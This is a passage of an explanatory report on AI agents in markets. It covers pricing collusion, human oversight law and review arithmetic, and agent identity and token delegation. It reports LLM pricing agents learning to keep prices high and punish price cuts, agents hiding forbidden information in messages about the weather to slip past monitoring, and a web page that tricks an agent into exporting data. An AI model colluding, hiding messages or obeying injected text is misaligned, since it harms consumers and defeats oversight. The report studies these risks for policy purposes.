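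Fast software makes the condition easier to meet. If the rival took two rounds to notice the cut, the undercutter would earn 16 twice, and the condition would become δ² ≥ 6/11, or δ of at least about 0.74. Agents that check prices every few minutes remove that delay. They also shorten each round, which pushes δ towards 1, because a profit due in five minutes is worth almost as much as a profit now.

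High prices are harder to sustain with more sellers. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), a theoretical paper on markets that mix AI agents and people, starts from a standard game in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers and sellers tied for the lowest price split them. If N sellers share a total profit of 1 per round, each earns 1/N. A seller that slightly undercuts the others earns nearly 1 in that round and nothing afterwards. High prices therefore hold only if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/N, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten.

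The game doesn't explain how two sellers who never speak would arrive at the high price, since competing in every round is just as stable. People usually move from competing to the high price by talking, so the important evidence is whether agents do so on their own.

### What pricing agents have done in experiments

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), tested Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a score for each price in each situation and gradually shifts to the prices that have earned the most. Two such programs sold similar products that cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, while a price of about 1.92 would maximise the sellers' joint profit. The programs could not communicate and nobody had instructed them to cooperate, but they typically earned 70 to 90% of the extra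 profit that perfect collusion would have brought.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price too, and both prices rose back to roughly their earlier levels over the next several rounds. This is a milder version of the punishment in the game, and it is the best reason to call the result collusion rather than a failure to learn how to compete. However, the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behavior, and at one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years.

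Language models don't need that learning period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent received the price history and its own earlier notes. The researchers used two versions of the instructions, neither of which mentioned collusion. One told the agent not to undermine profitability, and the other told it that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales volume. A pricing manager could write either instruction without thinking about competition law. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, and were higher with the first.

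The agents also wrote down their reasoning. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes how Fish and colleagues reset agents, implanted different text in their plans and ran them again, which nobody can do with a human manager. The results suggested that agents avoided price cuts partly because they expected retaliation. When prices did fall, the agents' responses resembled punishment.

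GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the experiments on teams of agents showed how much results can vary between models. Newer work has concentrated on how robust the effect is. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues told each agent to maximise its discounted profits, with later rounds counting for less, as in the game above. They ran 100 markets under ten conditions that varied how alike the agents were. A market could last 1,000 rounds, which took two to three days to compute. According to the CMA, they found that having more agents, and more diverse ones, can reduce the risk of collusion. The effect of numbers matches the game's prediction. An average of ten runs per condition is not many, but the finding on diversity matters for policy because it suggests that a market is riskier when everyone uses the same kind of agent.

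### Petrol stations, and whether the laboratory is too simple

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that these results carry over to real markets. Most of the experiments have two sellers, steady demand, no new entrants and no large buyer who can threaten to go elsewhere. The competing agents are often copies of one another. A real pricing agent would face rivals with different software and costs, and some who still set prices by hand. In such a market, an agent could easily mistake a rival's clearance sale for the start of a price war and cut its own price in response, and the high price would collapse.

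The main reply is a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, which the CMA also cites. It examined the period after pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as much more frequent price changes. Stations with no nearby competitor did not raise their margins after adopting. In places with two competing stations, margins did not change when only one adopted. When both adopted, margins rose by 28%, according to the 2020 working paper, and the rise began about a year after the second station adopted. The version published in 2024, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, likewise reports that in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted.

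Better demand forecasting does not easily explain this, because it should have helped a monopolist too. The delay fits software that slowly learns not to undercut competitors, but the researchers never saw the software. Two neighbouring stations may have bought it from the same supplier, so the cause could have been a shared tool rather than two tools that learned separately. The law treats those cases differently. The study also predates language-model agents.

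Two other replies to the sceptics are weaker but still relevant. Plenty of real markets, including many local ones, have only two or three sellers. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) also reports findings that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices. The experiments establish that agents can reach high prices without instruction, and the petrol station evidence makes it likely that something similar has happened in at least one real market, but nobody has shown that it is common. The CMA names only two field studies in its review and describes a research area with no overall consensus.

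### Rivals that use one pricing service

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their rents and leases, and that the software used this data to recommend prices to all of them. If this is true, the landlords did not need to talk to one another, because RealPage already had the information they would have exchanged.

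RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars its software from using rivals' confidential data to recommend rents, and the software can train on such data only if it is at least twelve months old. A monitor checks compliance. Renters had also filed their own suits. In 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee let the main one proceed, but under a standard that requires the renters to prove harm to competition rather than letting the court presume it. Many landlords have since settled.

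The settlement covers data flows. It would not prevent two landlords from each running an agent that reads public listings and learns to keep rents up. A federal appeals court made a similar distinction in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, an August 2025 decision about Las Vegas hotels. It held that the hotels' separate decisions to license the same pricing software did not restrain trade. The claimants had not shown that the software pooled the hotels' confidential information, and each hotel remained free to reject the software's recommendations.

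California has gone somewhat further. AB 325, in force since January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, confidential or not, to influence a price or another commercial term. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, which was largely illegal already. It also prohibits coercing someone to adopt the price the algorithm recommends, even if rivals have no agreement.

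AB 325 also changes what a claimant must put in a complaint under California's competition statute. The claimant must allege enough to make an agreement plausible, but need not allege facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. This change may matter more than the prohibitions, because most evidence about a pricing agent, including its instructions and logs, is inside the company that runs it, and claimants usually see it only after a judge has let the case proceed.

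In Britain, the CMA is investigating the hotel groups Hilton, IHG and Marriott, and the data supplier CoStar, over the hotels' use of a shared CoStar data tool. The law firm TLT's briefing, *CMA focus on AI and competition law*, takes this as a sign that suppliers of such tools may be liable too. When Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026) appeared in April, the CMA had not yet formed a view on whether anyone had broken the law. It does, however, tell firms in general that they may be breaking the law if they can reasonably expect a recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has told them that it does. Firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm can now apply for leniency if they report it.

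### Rivals that run on the same model

Now suppose the two kettle suppliers have never shared a pricing service. Each has built its own agent and feeds it only public prices and its own sales figures, but both agents run on the same language model. This is plausible because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026, according to *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) from the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence.

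Two copies of one model may respond to the same market in the same way, and each may in effect predict the other well. Researchers treat this as a separate route to high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) tests learning algorithms and language models against each other in a two-seller market. It redraws the sellers' policies whenever both would get the same policy or a pair trained together, so that any collusion observed has another cause. Real markets do not exclude such pairings.

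None of the rules described so far clearly covers this case. No confidential information passes between the suppliers, and choosing a popular model is not an agreement. Under AB 325, a claimant could argue that the shared model is a common pricing algorithm because both suppliers use it on competitors' data, but that argument would probably fail without an agreement or coercion.

The French opinion instead examines competition among the companies that supply agents, including what they need to enter the market and how agents are becoming the place where people start browsing and shopping. The opinion is advisory and imposes no duties on firms that use agents to set prices. It also says that services able to handle a purchase were not yet available in France, which was true until OpenAI extended Dots to Europe in December. Still, if diversity among agents does make collusion less likely, a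 more competitive market for models would protect shoppers in other markets too.

The UK's market investigation power fits the case better, because it lets the CMA impose remedies for coordination without establishing that the firms reached any understanding, tacit or explicit. The remedies address future conduct and do not punish anyone, which seems fair to suppliers who could not have known what their agents would do. However, the process is slow, and the CMA has to choose a market to examine before it has proof.

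In 1962 Donald Turner, an American competition lawyer, made the classic argument against prohibiting tacit collusion. He argued that a seller with few rivals cannot help considering how they are likely to react, and that no court can sensibly order it to stop. The argument is weaker for software, because a court can order a firm to change an agent's instructions and an expert can test whether the change worked. Joseph Harrington, an economist, therefore proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit certain pricing algorithms themselves. Investigators would feed an algorithm invented market data to see whether it punishes a rival's price cut.

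Competing sellers also match each other's price cuts, so an investigator would have to show that the agent cuts its price to restore the high price, and not merely to keep its customers. Calvano and colleagues could show this because they knew the competitive price in their artificial market, but nobody knows the competitive price of kettles. Such a test might catch an agent with an obvious pattern of punishment, but a broad ban could discourage price cuts that customers want.

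For now the CMA relies on advice. It suggests that firms test how an agent's behaviour changes with the wording of its prompts, and add explicit constraints against collusion. The experiment with GPT-4 supports the first suggestion, since changing a sentence or two of the prompt changed the prices. It gives less assurance that the second would work, because an agent told not to collude still needs some other way to choose a price, and may classify avoiding a price war as ordinary prudence.

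### Agents that exchange messages

If the agents do communicate, the case looks more familiar. One supplier's agent might tell the other that it will charge £24 from Monday, perhaps through a marketplace they both use. *AI and consumer markets*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, treats agents that exchange pricing signals as a serious risk under UK law, even if no person gave an instruction at the time. Bristows, another law firm, warns that concerns can arise wherever an agent reduces uncertainty between competitors, which could include discounts or the division of customers as well as price.

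A firm can hardly defend itself by saying that nobody read the message. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published in March, the CMA holds a business responsible for its agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company built the agent. That guidance concerns the treatment of customers, as does much of *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a later DRCF statement on personal agents by the CMA and three other regulators. On competition law, Greenberg Traurig says the CMA's established position is that the ban on cartels still applies to algorithmic systems that businesses operate. In the US, a court would have to decide whether a firm can consciously commit itself to a scheme through software that no employee was watching.

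A message that discloses a competitor's price can be legitimate. When a retailer's purchasing agent tells one supplier that another has offered £22.50, it is bargaining for a lower price. The same message would be worrying if the suppliers were using the retailer's agent to share their prices with each other. An investigator could not tell which was happening from the message alone, and would need to know what each side did next.

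Sometimes agents' messages will show no visible sign of collusion. The CMA cites experiments by Motwani and colleagues in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather. A firm that searched its agents' messages for prices would find nothing. Investigators therefore have to watch the prices themselves, and the CMA is already screening markets for signs of algorithmic collusion.

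## Human review of decisions made at machine speed

People usually propose to prevent failures like these by having a person check what the agents do. Laws and company policies call this human oversight, or keeping a human in the loop. These terms cover four arrangements, which differ in when the person acts and how much work the person has to do.

### Four ways to involve a person

When every action needs prior approval, the harness holds each call until someone agrees to it. The buyer of the kettles would approve the first message to the supplier, then the address, the order and the payment. The buyer sees every action before it takes effect, but the agent can't work faster than the buyer can read.

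Under supervision, the agent goes ahead while a person watches and can correct or stop it. This takes less time but helps only if the person notices a problem before it causes harm.

Review afterwards means somebody examines finished actions, whether all of them, a sample, or only those that draw a complaint. It can lead to a refund or a better instruction, but the reviewer can't unsend an email.

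The buyer's limit of £24 a kettle is a rule set in advance. A person decides once, and software applies that decision to every call. Such a rule needs hardly any further attention, but it covers only what its author foresaw. For example, the buyer's instructions would not stop the agent from ordering kettles with the wrong plug.

Only approval beforehand and review afterwards are strictly human review, because in both a person examines a particular action. Oversight is broader. Reid and colleagues define it as keeping agents' activity visible enough for the people responsible to interpret it and intervene. A spending limit that nobody monitors does not meet that definition.

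In Article 14 of the EU AI Act, "human oversight" mostly means supervision with the power to intervene. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, usually forbids decisions in which no person took a meaningful part. Where it makes an exception, the affected person can demand a review afterwards. Rules set in advance are not enough on their own under either article.

### Article 14 and a thirty-step plan

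The European Commission's edition of *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. These people must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. "Provider" is the Act's term for a company that develops a high-risk AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

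Deployers have matching duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

After an amendment in July 2026, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education and credit assessment among the Annex III uses. Buying kettles is not one of them, so Article 14 would not apply to the purchasing agent.

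Suppose an employer asks an AI recruitment agent to find five people to interview, and the agent does this in thirty steps. It collects 400 applications and scores them at step 12. At step 13 it drops all but the twenty with the highest scores. It then checks qualifications and references, shows a manager five names at step 29, and emails the rejected applicants at step 30.

It is unclear whether the manager has overseen this system, because Article 14 does not specify whether people must be able to oversee each step, the plan or only the final list. It requires measures in proportion to the system's risk, autonomy and context, a standard that a court could apply but that sets no threshold. The right to override the "output" suits a system that returns a result and waits. In this case the result is five names, and a manager who rejects all five still doesn't learn who the other 380 were.

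The stop button raises a similar difficulty. If the manager presses it when half of the rejections have gone out, the resulting state is hard to call safe. The button also stops only the employer's own system, so if the agent has handed the reference checks to another company's agent, that agent keeps running.

The Act requires human approval before action in only one case. At least two competent people must each confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before a deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Legislators could have required such a check elsewhere but chose not to.

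### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies in every sector and to even the simplest software. It binds the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to process personal data. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, divided the article into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If all three hold, the decision is unlawful unless a contract makes it necessary, legislation authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene.

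The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the personal data it held on her and to delete some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

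The court disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is low. Because the lender "draws strongly" on the score, the court held that calculating it is itself a decision. It also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score's logic to OQ, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not have that information.

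Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty therefore falls on the agency as well as the lender. It seems to follow that adding a person at the last step does not solve the problem if an earlier step has settled the outcome. The score would still count as an automated decision if a bank employee signed the refusal but nearly always followed the score.

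Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that it was far from clear that a score is a decision, and that the court relied in its judgment on the German court's description of what lenders do with the score. A scoring firm's legal duties therefore depend on how lenders use its scores, which the firm may not know.

### Where the decision lies in the kettle order

The credit score in the kettle order describes a company, so Article 22 doesn't protect the retailer. Suppose instead that the buyer is a woman who runs a kitchen shop in her own name. The scoring service gives her a low score, and the supplier's sales agent refuses her 30 days' credit without anyone at the supplier looking at her case. She has to pay at once or go without the kettles.

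The refusal could count as the decision, assuming that losing the credit affects her significantly. Under SCHUFA, the score could also count if the sales agent relies on it heavily enough. That reliance is harder to establish for a language model, which gives the score no fixed weight, than for a bank, which often has a written cut-off. An investigator could rerun the same application many times with a high score and a low one, and count how often the answer changes. If the low score turned 95 approvals in 100 into refusals, the agent would clearly be drawing strongly on the score, but if it turned only ten, the agent probably would not be. The court gave no figure for the cases in between.

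Longer chains are harder still. The scoring service might send its score to a risk agent, which passes only the words "high risk" to the sales agent. The sales agent relies entirely on that phrase. The court's reasoning could cover both the score and the phrase, since the court refused to treat the score as mere preparation for someone else's decision. But the case involved only one agency, one lender and one applicant. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner drew a parallel with AI systems that prepare decisions, according to DataGuidance's notice *Hamburg*.

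### Britain's change to the rule

Britain inherited Article 22 but has since replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose provisions on automated decisions took full effect on 5 February 2026. Firms may now generally make significant decisions about people by software alone, though tight restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other decisions, the firm must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by Erskine-Fox, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". In practice, the human check moves from before the decision to after it, and often happens only if the affected person asks.

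A decision counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". The Act leaves "meaningful" undefined, although ministers can specify cases by regulation. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, warns that a firm that misidentifies the decision can easily misjudge whether a person was involved at the right point. In the recruitment agent example, the manager chooses among the five finalists, but the decision about the 380 applicants dropped at step 13 came sixteen steps before that choice.

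The ICO found that many employers described their recruitment tools as decision support, but that in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement, Inside Privacy reports. The final guidance was still "forthcoming" on 13 November, when the ICO published *AdTech 3.0* (2026). British courts may consider the EU court's SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it, because it dates from after Brexit.

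### How many reviewers it would take

Suppose a company's agents make 60,000 calls an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to read one and decide. The number of people who must be reviewing at any moment is

60,000 × 30 ÷ 3,600 = 500

with no pauses. A week has 168 hours, or 4.2 working weeks of 40 hours, so the company would have to employ about 2,100 reviewers to cover it, before holidays and sick leave. The agents would also slow down. A task of thirty calls, each made after the last, would spend at least 15 minutes waiting for approval.

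Reid and colleagues explain that adding agents makes this worse because there are more actions and messages, and each is harder to interpret when the reason for one agent's call may lie in another agent's message. Thirty seconds may then be too little time for a human to review a decision.

A random sample of 1% is 600 calls an hour, which five people can review. That is enough to detect common faults. If 2% of calls contain a wrong delivery date, the reviewers will see about twelve of them an hour. Sampling also works well when identical agents all fail at once, although thousands of calls may go through before anyone reacts.

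Rare faults mostly escape. If six of the 60,000 calls in an hour are harmful, the chance that the sample contains even one of them is

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.059

or about 6%. In the other 94% of hours, the reviewers see nothing wrong. On average, a hundred harmful calls take place for each one that reaches a reviewer, and that reviewer still has to recognise it.

Sampling single calls also breaks up sequences. An agent might read a customer's file and later email an attachment to an outside address. Either call could be routine, and only the two together show a leak. A 1% sample of calls has a one in 10,000 chance of including both. Sampling whole tasks improves those odds without giving reviewers more calls to check. If each task takes thirty calls, the company runs 2,000 tasks an hour, and the five reviewers can check twenty complete tasks instead of 600 separate calls. Their chance of seeing both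 halves of the leak rises to one in a hundred. But even a complete task shows only one firm's side of an exchange, so the retailer's reviewers would still not see the supplier's credit check.

### How people review in practice

The arithmetic so far holds only if reviewers stop the harmful calls they see. Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends, gives reason to doubt that they will. In a simulated flight task that Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 1999, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at monitoring than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but people can know about a bias and still have it.

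The most direct evidence on agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default used to ask its user to approve each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

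The result may deserve less weight because the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and because Anthropic published the figures to justify asking users less often. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful. Even if programmers protecting their own files were three times as alert, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

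In ordinary use, people approved 97% of requests, which alone proves little because most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Users see a plan once, in plain language, when they have an opinion about it. Some surely just wanted the work done differently, so the 39% does not measure how well people spot danger. It does suggest that people engage more with a plan than with the thirtieth command they are asked to approve.

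Experienced users are more likely to let an agent run without approving its steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code fewer than fifty times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newer users.

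Anthropic interprets this as a move from approval to supervision, and it may be right. But it acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Most interruptions also serve purposes other than checking safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

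Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. Some human involvement was apparent in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, so people seem to be least involved in the work that is hardest to check. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected a person where there was none.

These measurements cover one developer's models, used mainly for programming, where tests quickly expose many mistakes and the user is often at the screen. The approval habits they describe are also becoming less common. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automated check instead of step-by-step approval, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

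### Does human review between machines give false assurance?

Jeremiah Bohr argued in January 2026 that the prevailing approach to oversight makes a category error by applying tools built around a human controller to behaviour that arises from coordination between agents rather than from any single agent. Bohr's alternative, coordination transparency, focuses on the exchanges between agents. It consists of interaction logs, live monitoring of how agents coordinate, hooks that allow intervention, and boundary conditions.

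Some of the evidence supports Bohr's diagnosis. Approving each request in the nine-agent resource experiment would not have revealed which groups were doing badly. A sales director who approved a price of £24 every morning would be approving an ordinary price, even if two suppliers' agents had learned not to undercut each other. Human approval does harm in such cases because it makes the outcome look as though somebody had examined it.

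The diagnosis doesn't fit every case, because many processes that involve several agents end in a single act that a person can judge without knowing how the agents got there. The retailer makes one payment for the kettle order, however many agents worked on it. A buyer who sees a request to pay £46,200 for 2,000 kettles can tell whether the retailer wants them at that price.

Bohr's remedy, live monitoring, is also open to human error. If people do the monitoring, they must watch mostly normal activity for a rare pattern, and people with an automated aid monitored badly in the flight simulator. If software does it, somebody must still choose what it looks for and have the authority to act on an alarm.

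### Should people review only what cannot be undone?

Others would reserve human review for irreversible or high-stakes actions. Anthropic opposes laws that require approval of every action, arguing that they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer and that it matters more whether people can intervene. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic benefits when its agents run without interruption, but the number of reviewers needed to approve every action also supports its position.

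Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the calls in its sample were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. At 60,000 calls an hour, that would be 480 irreversible calls an hour, fewer than the 600 in the 1% random sample. The table shows how many people each policy would need at any moment.

| What people review | Calls an hour | Time per call | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 60,000 | 30 seconds | 500 |
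| A random 1% | 600 | 30 seconds | 5 |
| Irreversible calls, if they are 0.8% | 480 | 30 seconds | 4 |
| The same calls, with more care | 480 | 5 minutes | 40 |
| One binding step in every thirty-call task | 2,000 | 5 minutes | 167 |

Paying four people to check every irreversible call is a much better use of money than paying five to check calls at random. But the 0.8% comes from a model's classification of about a million calls, nearly half of them in software engineering. If every task ends in an order or a payment, as it might at a large retailer, the last row of the table applies and the company needs 167 reviewers. It would probably have to raise the threshold for review to, say, orders above £10,000.

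Someone also has to identify in advance which actions are irreversible, and that can depend on the counterparty. The retailer can cancel the kettle order until the supplier ships it, which might take a week, or minutes if the warehouse is automated. A list of irreversible tools may therefore be out of date within months.

Damage that builds up from small steps is a harder problem. The selling program in the 2010 flash crash made many sales, none of which would have looked alarming by itself. A supplier's agent can change its price again tomorrow, so a rule that sends irreversible actions to a person for review would never flag a collusive price. For harms of this kind, Bohr is right that somebody has to look at the pattern of actions.

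Fewer requests would not necessarily make people vigilant. The testers who had seen few requests still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. A reviewer with five minutes, a readable summary and real authority to refuse might do far better. The figures on plans give some hint of this, but Anthropic's experiment did not test it.

All these limits shift more of the work of review to rules set in advance. Reid and colleagues reach the same conclusion because agents act so fast. But people can be as careless in writing a rule as in approving a request. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules allowed any code written in Python, a general-purpose programming language, so in practice they allowed almost everything.

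## Agent identity and delegated authority

A rule set in advance, such as the buyer's limit of £24 a kettle, is useless unless the software that enforces it can tell which calls it applies to. When the purchasing agent asks the payment service to pay the supplier £46,200, the service has four questions to settle:

1. Which agent is this?
2. Who is its principal?
3. What may the agent do for that principal?
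4. Is this payment within that permission?

Identification means giving the agent and its principal each a unique name or number. Authentication means checking that this identifier belongs to the caller, usually by testing whether the caller holds a secret that nobody else should have. Authorisation means that somebody decides beforehand what the agent may do, and the service checks each call against that permission.

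A service can verify a caller's identity and still allow an action it should block. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a company that hurriedly launches a procurement assistant and lets it use an existing software login with broad permissions. Within two weeks, the assistant has placed orders without competitive bidding, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. Every login is genuine, but nobody has limited the permissions to what the job requires.

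Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that, conversely, a service can establish that an agent has authority for an action without learning who gave it. A cinema, for example, can check that a ticket is valid without learning who bought it.

### Which agent is calling

"This agent" could mean a product that thousands of firms use, or one running copy of it. Flanagan reports that engineers at a recent meeting of the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed how existing identifiers blur this distinction. The distinction affects what has to be shut down when something goes wrong. If an attacker has taken over one copy of the purchasing agent, the retailer wants to stop that copy and leave the others running. If the product itself has a flaw, stopping one copy leaves the same flaw in all the others.

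Many agents have no identity of their own. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency NIST, describes how people commonly share their passwords with agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry group that maintains login standards, warned NIST that this makes the person and the agent indistinguishable in logs. In an example from Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a malicious web page tricks an agent into exporting a customer list at 2 a.m., and the records show an employee with the right access running an ordinary export.

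NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. Employers can arrange this for the agents they run, but a shop can't do so for its customers' agents. If customers have given their passwords to their agents, the shop may not be able to tell an agent from a human. The FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is working on credentials that would link an agent to its user, but in August the work was still at an early stage.

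### A delegation chain in the kettle order

Suppose the purchasing agent uses two sub-agents, one to compare suppliers and one to pay. The table shows what each party might hold.

| Holder | May do | Spending limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Buy any stock | £100,000 a month | When the buyer leaves the job |
| Purchasing agent | Get quotes, order kettles and pay for them | £48,000 | 17:00 |
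| Comparison sub-agent | Get quotes for kettles | £0 | 15:00 |
| Payment sub-agent | Pay one supplier for one order | £46,200 | 14:10 |

The buyer logs in and approves the purchasing agent's limits, which are based on buying 2,000 kettles at £24 each. The retailer's authorisation server, the program that issues its tokens, then gives the agent a token with those limits. When it needs to pay, the purchasing agent exchanges this token at the server for a narrower one, which it gives to the payment sub-agent.

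Token exchange has been a published standard since January 2020. As Darinor explains, it puts both the human who delegated and the software that acts into the same token. A newer standard, Rich Authorization Requests, allows detailed limits in place of a general permission to "make payments". With both, the payment sub-agent's token could look like this:

```
{"iss": "retailer-authorisation-server",
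 "sub": "buyer-017",
 "act": {"sub": "payment-sub-agent",
         "act": {"sub": "purchasing-agent"}},
 "aud": "payment-service",
 "authorization_details": [{
     "type": "payment",
     "payee": "kettle-supplier",
     "max_amount": 46200,
     "currency": "GBP"}],
 "exp": 1801577400}
```

The first line is the issuer, which signs the token so that any change can be detected. "Sub" is the subject, here the buyer. "Act" is the actor, and the agent that delegated to it is nested inside. "Aud" is the audience, the only service that should accept the token. The last line is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 14:10 on 2 February 2027.

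Under the standard, a service that controls access must consider only the current actor and treat the earlier, nested ones only as information. The payment service therefore has a record that the purchasing agent was involved, but it doesn't check whether that agent was entitled to delegate. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* calls this the hard problem. Existing methods handle one agent acting for one person, it says, but responsibility and permissions can fragment when agent A delegates to B and B calls C. NIST mentions a draft standard, Transaction Tokens, that is meant to carry the context along the chain and narrow the authority at each step.

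Narrowing means that a sub-agent's token allows no action that its parent's token doesn't, and has no higher limit and no later expiry. The authorisation server can check this by comparing the two tokens. But suppose the purchasing agent, after an error message, starts a second payment sub-agent and gets it a token for £46,200 as well. Each token is within the parent's £48,000 limit, but together they permit payments of £92,400. To prevent this, either the server must deduct each new limit from what the parent has left (£1,800 after the first token), or the payment service must keep a running total for the order.

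The retailer's chain of delegation also stops at the supplier. When the purchasing agent sends its request to the sales agent, it passes on a task but no authority. The sales agent then calls the credit-scoring service with the supplier's own token, which the retailer can't limit or cancel.

### How a revocation reaches the last agent

Suppose the buyer discovers at 14:00 that the supplier is a fraud and cancels the purchasing agent's authority. The payment may still go through, depending on how the payment service checks tokens. If the service verifies only the signature and expiry time, the check is fast because it doesn't require contacting the retailer, but it doesn't detect the cancellation. The payment sub-agent's token then keeps working until it expires at 14:10.

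At one call a second, a stolen or cancelled token that lasts an hour allows up to 3,600 more calls, and one that lasts five minutes allows 300. Chains can make this worse. Suppose each holder can exchange its token for a new one with a fresh lifetime L, at a server that doesn't know about the cancellation. The second token can begin just before the first expires, the third just before the second expires, and so on. With n tokens in the chain, the last one may work for up to

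n × L

after the buyer has cancelled the first. Three tokens of an hour each give three hours. If no token may outlast its parent, the maximum is L however long the chain is.

The payment service could check every token with the retailer's server before accepting it. Cancellation would then take effect at the next call, provided that cancelling a parent token also cancels its children. But this adds a message to each call, reveals everything the agents do to the server, and halts all the agents if the server fails. Many companies will probably use short-lived tokens for routine work and reserve the extra check for payments. Neither method reverses a payment that has already gone through.

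NIST complains that developers often give agents long-lived keys instead, which end up unprotected in configuration files and logs. Most access tokens also work for whoever holds them. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession addresses this by requiring the agent to also sign each call with a private key that never leaves its own system, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens in September. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, similarly proposes short-lived identities for agents that are tied to verifiable claims and can be revoked.

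### The confused deputy

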